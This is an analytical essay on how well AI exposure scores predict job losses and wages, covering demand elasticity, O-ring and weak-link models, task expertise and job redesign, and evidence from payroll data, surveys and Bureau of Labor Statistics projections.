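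Across the 178 occupations with enough matched tools to analyse, the supply of tools has a correlation of 0.54 with exposure. It also correlates with experts' views of what agents can do, but not with what workers want to automate. Exposure is almost unrelated to whether the tools do the routine or the specialised parts of a job. They tend to do the specialised parts in healthcare and computing, and the routine parts in legal and production work.

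A published tool shows that a developer thought a piece of work was specific enough to hand to a machine, but not that the tool works reliably or that anyone uses it. Stein points out that even a downloaded tool may never be used. Publishing has also become easier because AI helped write 62% of new tool servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Growth in the number of tools is therefore weaker evidence of demand than it would have been when people wrote them all.

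A task may also have been automated even if researchers find no tool for it, because a firm that connects an agent to its own accounts has little reason to publish the connection. Cohere therefore calls its 2.6% a minimum, but counting private tools would increase the total number of tools as well as the number that match a task, so the percentage could rise or fall. Only the number of matched tasks is certain not to fall as researchers find more tools.

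### Slow adoption or a wrong label?

If AI does a task well under real conditions but few workers use AI for it, adoption is slow. If AI fails at the real version of a task labelled as exposed, the label was too generous. Heavy use of AI for a task labelled as unexposed suggests the label was too strict or is outdated.

Much of the gap for writing, research and data analysis looks like slow adoption. Models do well on tests of this work, but for nearly every such task, a large share of the people who do it don't use AI. Experience also seems to matter. Among people who use AI at work, those who started at least six months earlier use it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Bick and colleagues also found that workers are more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks are suited to it. This suggests that people apply what they learn on one task to others,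 although enthusiasts may also end up in jobs with more tasks suited to AI.

Clerical work is harder to interpret. Bick and colleagues used the ζ scores to predict each occupation's adoption rate, and some of the largest errors were these:

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
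| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Medical secretaries handle confidential records, so rules may keep them from using AI that could do the work. Receptionists deal with people in person, and their exposure label may be too high. For data entry, the gap may come partly from the survey, since surveys of workers can miss tasks that are fully automated. If a firm's software reads invoices without anyone's help, the clerk no longer does that task and has no AI use to report.

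The label for research scientists was probably too low, or has become too low as AI has got better at science. The figure for construction equipment operators calls for more caution, because they may use AI for paperwork that has little to do with operating a digger, and because the results include occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With a sample that small, an adoption rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

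These predictions also come from a line fitted to actual adoption, so the errors above and below it roughly cancel out. They can show that receptionists, compared with other workers, use AI less than their score suggests, but not whether the whole workforce is slow to adopt it.

Researchers could settle many of these cases by testing the tasks with the largest gaps. They would give current agents the records and software that workers use, ask people in the occupation to judge the results, and count the time spent checking. Where the agents succeed, researchers could survey workers and employers to find out whether cost, rules or lack of experience keeps them from using AI. If adoption is slow because people are still learning, repeated surveys should show use rising even among workers who keep the same AI model. If the model cannot do the task, use should stay low until a better one arrives.

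## Why exposure does not translate directly into job losses

Even if agents pass such tests and firms adopt them for every exposed task, the share of jobs lost may not match the share of work exposed. An occupation with 40% of its work exposed would lose 40% of its jobs only if customers bought the same amount as before and firms left the rest of each job unchanged. Neither is likely, so the losses could be smaller or larger than 40%.

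### Cheaper work and the demand for it

If AI halves the labour needed for each unit of output and the price falls in step, the effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 1%. If the elasticity, ε, stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each unit takes half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of:

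0.5 × 2^ε = 0.5^(1 − ε)

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

The same technical change can thus eliminate 29% of an occupation's jobs or double its size. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each make ten. The firm then needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but more than ten workers if the lower price raises sales to more than a hundred a day.

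Halving the labour is a much larger change than current evidence typically shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts most productivity gains from AI in real workplaces at 15 to 30%. A 25% gain cuts the labour needed per unit of output by a fifth. Employment would then fall by 11% with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 25% with an elasticity of 2.

However, the growth cases depend on the generous assumption that the price falls as much as the labour. If wages are half of a firm's costs, halving the labour per unit of output lowers the price by at most 25%, even if the AI is free and the firm passes on the whole saving. With an elasticity of 2, employment then falls by 11% instead of doubling, and it grows only if the elasticity exceeds 2.4. The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant as prices keep falling. A business might pay for weekly bank reconciliations instead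 of monthly ones if they became cheap, but it would have little use for hourly ones.

The formula also assumes that people do the extra work. Steele and Cruz argue that employment grows only if demand responds strongly to price and the remaining human labour is hard to replace with technology. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops the assumption and simulates a labour market in which firms can fill a position with a person or an AI worker. With an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts growth, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. It rises by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and hardly at all with 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case, because firms fill many new positions with AI workers when they can expand and replace existing staff with AI otherwise.

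In the simulation with an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for 60% of the lost jobs and layoffs for the rest, so a forecast that counts only layoffs would miss most of the losses.

To apply any of this to real occupations, economists need elasticities, and few good estimates exist. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report from OpenAI, had a language model supply them. The model estimated how much more of each occupation's output customers would want within two to three years if it became 10% cheaper. Software developers and graphic designers came out among the most elastic occupations, and firefighters among the least. Richmond combined the answers with exposure scores and a judgement of whether the job needs a person, and sorted US jobs into four groups:

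- 18% are at higher risk of automation in the short term.
- 24% will reorganise around the tasks that still need people, and may shrink.
- 12% could grow because of AI.
- 46% are likely to see less change for now.

The 12% is the least certain of these figures. The highest elasticity in Richmond's chart is about 1.8, which is enough for jobs to grow if prices fall in proportion to labour, but not if labour is only half of costs. The elasticities for teachers, at 0.3 to 0.45, are well below the 0.72 that the report cites from a study of Wisconsin, although Richmond considers the estimates largely consistent with published research. The report describes its elasticities as rough proxies generated by GPT. Richmond finds almost no correlation between them and exposure, which shows that exposure and demand are separate questions.

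### When one task affects the value of another

Exposure scores add up tasks as if a firm could remove any of them without affecting the rest. In many jobs, a failure in one task spoils the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer built this idea into a model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to AI. Output is the quality of every task multiplied together:

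Output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

As Imas explains, a worker divides a fixed number of hours, h, among n tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. With equal shares, each task has quality a × h ÷ n, where a is the worker's productivity. If a machine takes over k tasks and does each with quality θ, the worker can spend all the hours on the others:

Output = θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

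Suppose a bookkeeping clerk has eight hours to do four tasks, and spending two hours on a task gives it a quality of 1. The table shows how output changes as a machine takes over more tasks.

| Tasks automated | Clerk's hours per remaining task | Output if the machine matches the clerk's original quality | Output if the machine is half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
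| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 0.06 |

When a machine takes over two of the clerk's four tasks, an exposure index would rate the job 50% exposed, yet the clerk's output quadruples. Output rises because the machine's work is worth more when the clerk does the other two tasks well, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Even a machine half as good as the clerk raises output if it takes over only one task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up tasks overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, and that pay can rise under partial automation.

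The weak point is the assumption that more time on a task keeps improving its quality. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents may well use the hours to prepare a better strategy, but a clerk who spends eight hours instead of two on calls to suppliers is unlikely to make the calls four times as good. If the extra time adds little, the firm will give the clerk more accounts to handle, and the number of clerks again depends on demand. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans suggests that if 90% of lawyers' work were automated, they might do the remaining 10% better and for more clients, or there might be fewer lawyers.

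*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) builds the weakest-link idea into an exposure index by giving each task the score of its least automatable activity. If AI can do four activities in a task perfectly and the fifth not at all, the average is 0.8 but the task scores 0. This is a fair measure of whether AI can finish the task alone but a poor measure of labour saved, since the firm needs a person for only one of the five activities. The index then uses weighted averages to combine tasks into occupations, so it ignores the dependence between tasks that Gans and Goldfarb describe.

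### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to economic growth. In its model, tasks are "weak links", meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another (technically, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is less than 1). If the elasticity were 0.5 and all tasks counted equally, total output would only double if machines made half of the tasks free and unlimited while the output of the other half stayed the same.

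As machine-made output becomes cheaper, it takes up a falling share of spending, and more of the economy's income goes to the scarce work that machines cannot do. In the model, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100% if a small set of tasks always needs people, while capital's share approaches 100% if machines can do every task. Income per person is much the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so economists might not be able to tell from decades of growth figures which way an economy was heading.

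Jones and Tonetti's model projects that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would be if growth did not accelerate. They call these numbers very preliminary. They had ChatGPT estimate how much of each sector's work machines had taken over in the past, and they say better estimates could change the results.

Even if weak links keep labour valuable overall, they do not protect any particular occupation. The tasks that still need people could all be in nursing and plumbing, in which case bookkeeping clerks could still lose their jobs.

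### What happens when the last task goes

The O-ring effect protects a worker only while at least one essential task needs a person. In the clerk's example, the machine's good work multiplies the value of the final human task, but once a machine does that task too, the clerk has nothing left to contribute.

A firm may keep a clerk even after a machine can do the last of the clerk's four tasks. With the other three automated, the clerk spends the whole day on the fourth and does it four times as well as before. Replacing the clerk with a machine that does the task only as well as the clerk originally did would reduce output from 4 to 1, so the firm would do this only if the wages saved were worth more than the lost output. The case for keeping the clerk weakens as the machine improves.

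Firms save the most by automating the last task in a job. Imas imagines a $10 million investment that automates a single task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker and saves only some time, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. Firms may therefore ignore a job for years and then quickly automate what remains of it. A reader commenting on Imas's essay predicts that office workers will become more and more valuable until suddenly they aren't. If so, rising pay in a highly exposed occupation would be poor evidence that the occupation is safe.

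Imas expects jobs with few core tasks to be most at risk. Long-haul truck drivers score low on language-model measures, but most of their work is driving, and companies already run autonomous trucks on some routes. Management consultants are highly exposed, but to replace them AI would have to do all of their research, analysis, presentations and client work. The prediction is plausible but hard to test with O\*NET, because the number of task statements for a job depends partly on how finely the database divides the work. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, have 28 task statements, but a single AI accounting agent might cover most of them.

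The last task may also be one the law reserves for people. Court reporters have some of the highest exposure scores, but Richmond notes that in most US jurisdictions a person must certify every transcript. That requirement guarantees work for some court reporters, but not all. If software produces the transcript and certifying it takes a tenth of the time, one reporter can cover many more hearings, and courts will not hold ten times as many just because transcripts are cheaper.

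### Whether the easy or the expert tasks go

Two occupations can lose the same share of their tasks to automation, yet employment can rise in one and fall in the other. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) attribute the difference to which tasks are automated. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls compared with other occupations.

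Taxi drivers once needed to know a city's streets and where to find passengers. Satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps removed the need for much of that expertise. Proofreading lost simple tasks, such as laying the proof and the original side by side, and kept or gained harder ones, such as checking grammar against reference books. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) quotes Autor as saying, "Proofreading used to mean spell-checking. Now it's about helping people write."

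| Change in the US, 1980–2018 | Employment | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Other occupations | +49% | +20% |

Taxi drivers' pay rose, but by less than the average. Most of their employment growth came after 2000, which fits the spread of navigation software and ride-hailing apps. But the apps also made rides easier to order, so some of the growth probably reflects higher demand rather than easier entry into the job.

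Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared, stayed or appeared. They measured expertise by vocabulary instead of judging each task by hand, on the theory that specialists use words that are rare elsewhere. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations whose remaining and new tasks required more expertise.

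An index of exposure to computers would have rated both inventory clerks and bookkeeping and accounting clerks highly, but employment rose in the first occupation and fell in the second. Software took over much of the bookkeeping and accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the harder reconciliations. Their employment fell by 32% between 1980 and 2018, and their pay rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their employment rose by 175%, and their pay fell by 13%.

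However, the framework explains only a small part of what happened across all occupations. In the charts from Autor's 2026 lecture on the study, changes in expertise account for about 4% of the variation in pay growth and 2% in employment growth, after controlling for broad occupational group. Autor and Thompson also find that occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink, as a simple exposure forecast would predict.

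Employment among accounting clerks may instead have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping and the remaining clerks could do it all, even though enough people had the right expertise. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, but they acknowledge that it is a plausible reading of the facts. Pay alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because pay could rise under either.

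The way automation changed an occupation in the past may not predict how it will change it next. Software left accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations, which are now among the tasks AI agents do best. If agents take them over, clerks will be left with receiving cheques and answering the telephone. More people could do that job, so the framework predicts lower pay and easier entry. Employment would rise only if firms wanted more of this work, which seems unlikely.

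### Jobs redrawn around agents

Autor and Thompson assume that the tasks that automation leaves to people stay together in the same occupation. A firm might instead give the cheques to a receptionist and the difficult accounts to an accountant, and employ no clerks. The occupation would then disappear, even though people still did every task that needed a person.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) describes a similar choice for a hospital whose AI reads medical images. The hospital could have the radiologist oversee the AI and continue their other work, such as advising physicians. Or it could leave the advising to a senior clinician and hire a specialist to monitor the AI. Gans shows that a study that holds job boundaries fixed can be wrong even about whether AI raises or lowers wages.

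Reorganisation can also extend automation to tasks that AI does badly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models production as a sequence of steps. A person must check the output of an isolated AI step, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the final result. Each handover between AI and a person therefore takes time, which exposure scores for individual steps do not measure.

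To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bank reconciliation has three steps: matching the entries, tracing the differences and posting the corrections. AI never fails at the first and third steps but traces the differences correctly only 60% of the time. A clerk takes 30 minutes to check the AI's output, and if it has failed, the AI tries again.

- Considered alone, tracing the differences takes the clerk 40 minutes by hand. Leaving it to AI takes an average of 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 minutes of checking, so the clerk should do it.
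- In the full workflow, keeping the clerk in the middle takes 30 + 40 + 30 = 100 minutes, because the clerk has to check the AI's work on either side.
- If AI does all three steps and the clerk checks only the end result, the clerk spends an average of 50 minutes.

The firm saves time by giving AI the tracing step, even though the clerk does it better. A rater who considered that step alone would reasonably leave it to the clerk, and so would underestimate how much of the clerk's work AI will take over.

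The paper's evidence is consistent with this. It combines exposure ratings with records of how people use Claude, and finds that AI tends to do steps that are next to each other. AI is also more likely to do the same kind of step when it does the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with equal shares of exposed steps, AI does less of the work where those steps are scattered. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model order them, and got similar results from business processes that practitioners had ordered. The pattern could have other causes, since neighbouring steps often use the same software, but it suggests that an unordered list of tasks leaves out important information.

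In this model, improvements in AI may have little effect for a while and then suddenly make a longer chain worthwhile. A forecast in which job losses rise smoothly with exposure would be too high at first and could later be too low.

Who gains from reorganisation also depends on how independently the AI works. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people. AI that can only give advice helps the less knowledgeable most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. Autonomous AI with the knowledge of a routine worker competes with them, while experts gain because they can put cheap AI agents to work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI. The 2023 rubric measures only time saved, so it could give a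 task the same label in both cases.

### New tasks, and whether people will do them

Exposure scores leave out new tasks, which can make up most of an economy's work within a lifetime. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that had not been invented in 1940. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers as an occupation before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. A forecast made in 1940 from a perfect list of that year's tasks would have missed most of the work people did in 2018.

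New work may not arrive in time or go to the people who need it. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) is subtitled "Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation". Even if the number of jobs eventually recovers, a clerk who loses a job at 55 may have retired by then.

A more basic objection is that AI may do the new tasks too. Earlier machines could do only what they were built or programmed to do, so people had an advantage at unfamiliar work. AI can learn from examples, and the same model can often take on a new task without anyone building a new machine. Even the new task of checking agents' output may not stay with people, since Anthropic's employees have already built tools to help with it.

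New human roles can be short-lived. In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both people and computers playing alone, until computers improved so much that the human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. They also take seriously a future in which AI does everything better and more cheaply and human labour loses its scarcity value.

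The past creation of new kinds of work is a good reason not to treat exposed tasks as lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence that new jobs will replace any that are lost. People will keep getting new tasks only if there are some that AI cannot do as cheaply, or that customers want or the law requires a person to do.

### A map of where change is possible

Defenders of exposure scores accept much of this criticism and make a narrower claim. Richmond says the four groups of jobs show where pressure may appear first and are "not job-loss forecasts". Lund and colleagues write that even updated scores "will always be signals, not forecasts". Gans, who criticises the indices in his work with Goldfarb, still considers tasks the right place to start, because one must know which parts of a job AI could do before asking what remains of it.

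To turn exposure measures into a forecast, Gans would ask which tasks are exposed, how much expertise the remaining tasks require, and whether workers can use the freed time to improve quality. He would also ask whether firms will redesign jobs, how demand will respond, and what the available data miss. Answering these questions requires information that O\*NET does not contain, such as how workers' use of time changes after a firm adopts AI. The Argument reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time.

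Exposure scores are a reasonable guide to which occupations to study, but not to which workers will lose their jobs. A high score is a good reason to survey an occupation's employers and track its hiring. A low score is less reassuring than it seems, because an index based on language models leaves out robots, and because a firm may give AI a task it is poorly suited to when automating the tasks around it.

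## Whether exposure scores have predicted changes in employment and wages

Most researchers who check exposure scores against the labour market use the same basic test. They rank occupations by exposure, take the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the starting point, and compare how employment has changed since then in the more and less exposed groups:

Gap = (change in exposed employment ÷ change in less exposed employment) − 1

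Each change is current employment divided by earlier employment. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that hits both equally, such as a general slowdown. It does not remove the effect of events that hit exposed occupations harder for reasons other than AI, and there were several possible ones around 2022. Interest rates began to rise in March of that year, technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and remote work may have made firms less willing to hire beginners. Any of these could have hurt office workers most, and office workers have high exposure scores.

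### Young workers in payroll records

The most closely watched test is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appear in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by the β scores that GPT-4 produced in 2023.

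Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed of five occupation groups, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed groups therefore fell by 19% relative to the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1). Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes from hiring, since those in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before.

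This large decline affected a small group, since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, so total employment at those ages fell by only 2%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%, compared with an average of 6%.

Many articles instead quote 16%, from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). That estimate controlled for firm-level shocks by comparing exposed and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month. If a firm cut all its hiring because of interest rates, the cut would affect both groups and drop out of the comparison.

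The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show how much the gap has grown. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The comparison within firms has also become less reliable. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers report that these estimates still pointed in the same direction after they improved how they match jobs to occupations, but depended more on the details of the method.

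The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as automation or augmentation to estimate the effect of each on employment, holding the other and total use constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one for workers over 40. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but outsourcing might, because the tasks people hand over to Claude completely may also be the easiest to outsource.

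### The dispute over the cause

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the gap to interest rates, while other critics pointed to over-hiring or remote work. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for such explanations. The figures are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

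| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (±7) | −19.3 (±6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (±8) | −17.4 (±7) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (±9) | −18.5 (±9) |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 (±10) | −5.9 (±15) |
| All three | −8.0 (±11) | −5.1 (±15) |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. However, the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Over-hiring in technology does not explain much either, because the results are similar when either computer occupations or technology firms are excluded.

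Studies disagree about how much of the apparent link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link remained. The two teams also define junior workers differently, one by role and the other by age, so it is unclear which team's data, if either, are at fault.

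Education is a more serious problem. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate by half or more, and zero then falls within the margin of error. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect graduates more because it is best at the kind of codified knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. They also find the gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which disrupted schooling cannot fully explain.

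Both readings fit the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no barely exposed jobs with a high share of graduates to compare with the exposed ones. The researchers treat the estimates with and without the education control as the ends of a range from roughly 9 to 18 points.

The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a simple return to normal should have ended there. Instead, relative employment kept falling, and it is now about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. But it fell about as fast in the two and a half years before ChatGPT (13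 points) as in the three and a half years after (17 points). Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

The size of the gap may not apply to the whole country either. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. They call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

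### Studies that find little or no effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the whole workforce. Its first analysis found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was in wide use, according to beSpacific's summary, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the lab also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, and that people without work were not increasingly coming from exposed occupations.

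A year later, the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 had a similar result, finding no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that should be most vulnerable, recent graduates. In the government's monthly household survey, recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

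These findings and the payroll results can both be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and becomes a sales assistant counts as employed, as do most of the young workers who took jobs in less exposed occupations. The unemployment rate would therefore miss much of the effect of a change in entry-level hiring.

Studies of hiring tend to find more of an effect. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports no effect on unemployment in the occupations with the highest observed exposure, but a barely statistically significant 14% fall in the rate at which young workers start jobs in them. Tucker found in government records that early-career hiring in exposed industries dropped just after ChatGPT appeared, although Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that some of these trends may have started earlier.

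*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, because firms did not hire people rather than because they laid people off. The estimate fits the payroll evidence on hiring, but it is weaker evidence about AI because it depends on how long the old trend would have continued and does not separate white-collar jobs that AI can do from those it can't.

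There is less evidence on pay than on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relationship between exposure and base pay. Among people who stayed in their jobs, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, reports the opposite of the payroll result, with no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in "real wage growth" in the occupations that use Claude most.

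They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which suggests that the 6.7% refers to the level of pay, not its growth rate. They also report a decline of 24.3% for service workers, which is implausibly large for an effect of AI within about two years and raises doubts about whether the comparison has isolated AI's effect at all.

### Whether the choice of score matters

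In the payroll data, the choice of exposure index mostly does not change the result, even though the indices disagree about individual occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures, including those of Felten and colleagues and a score based on conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13% in every case. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found no broad decline in exposed jobs, and its findings were also similar across five measures (EIG, 2025).

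The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because recent scores overlap heavily and all separate office work from manual work. Whether a study finds an effect seems to depend more on which workers and data it examines than on which score it uses.

The test also uses only the ranking of occupations by exposure, so even if AI caused the whole gap, the result would support the ranking but not any particular estimate of how much work is exposed.

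### How the US government uses exposure scores

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released AI exposure categories on 27 August 2026, together with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. The bureau combined five existing sources. Three compare AI's capabilities with the tasks or abilities an occupation requires, and two record what people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot for. It sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, and placed 206 in the top category.

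The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) lists many limitations of its categories. They do not estimate adoption, productivity or the replacement of workers, and they do not separate automation from augmentation. They are relative, so "very high" means only more exposed than most other occupations. The three theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and all five sources treat an occupation's tasks as independent of one another.

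The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses exposure scores in its employment projections mainly to select occupations for closer study. According to the bureau's slides, analysts used the scores of Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to find the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. The analysts then consult research and experts. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that they start from historical trends and adjust them conservatively where there is convincing evidence for a change. The bureau assumes that technology will progress at about its past rate but acknowledges that AI could speed up that progress.

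As a result, two occupations in the top category can have opposite projections. TechInformed reports that the bureau expects customer service jobs to fall by 5%, or 141,800, by 2035, and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4%. It expects office and administrative support jobs to fall by 4% and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7%, compared with growth of nearly 4% across all jobs. When the bureau projects a steep decline, AI is often only one of the causes. Telephone operators, for example, are losing work to automated phone systems.

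Agreement between exposure scores and these projections would not confirm the scores, because analysts used the scores to help choose which projections to reconsider. Actual employment is a better test. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The fall would have been larger without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing quickly. A one-percentage-point difference in a single year is suggestive at most, especially since several of these occupations were already shrinking before generative AI.

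### Did the jobs rated at high risk in 2013 shrink?

The scores that Frey and Osborne published in 2013 are old enough to check. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared them with US employment and pay between 2019 and 2024:

| Risk of automation, as rated in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
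|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to under 70%) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

Low-risk occupations did better, but the high-risk group did not do worst, partly because of one tiny occupation. The averages count every occupation equally, and the number of fashion and other models rose by 131%. Without this occupation, employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6%, the same as in the moderate group, and its pay would have risen by about 23%. The number of telemarketers, also rated high-risk, fell by 51%, while the number of industrial truck drivers rose by 28%.

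The 70 occupations are not a representative sample either. They come from a list of the jobs where Microsoft's AI assistant is most and least useful, which leaves out the large share of the workforce in between. When Broady and colleagues grouped the occupations by that newer measure instead of the 2013 ratings, the result reversed, with employment growing by 4% where AI is most useful and falling by about 1% where it is least useful. The 2013 ratings put many manual jobs at high risk and many writing jobs at low risk, and recent AI scores do roughly the opposite.

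*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) uses the OECD's later, lower risk estimates in a broader check of 21 countries and 38 occupational groups from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. Every country gained jobs overall, and Hyee adds that countries with more high-risk work did not grow more slowly.

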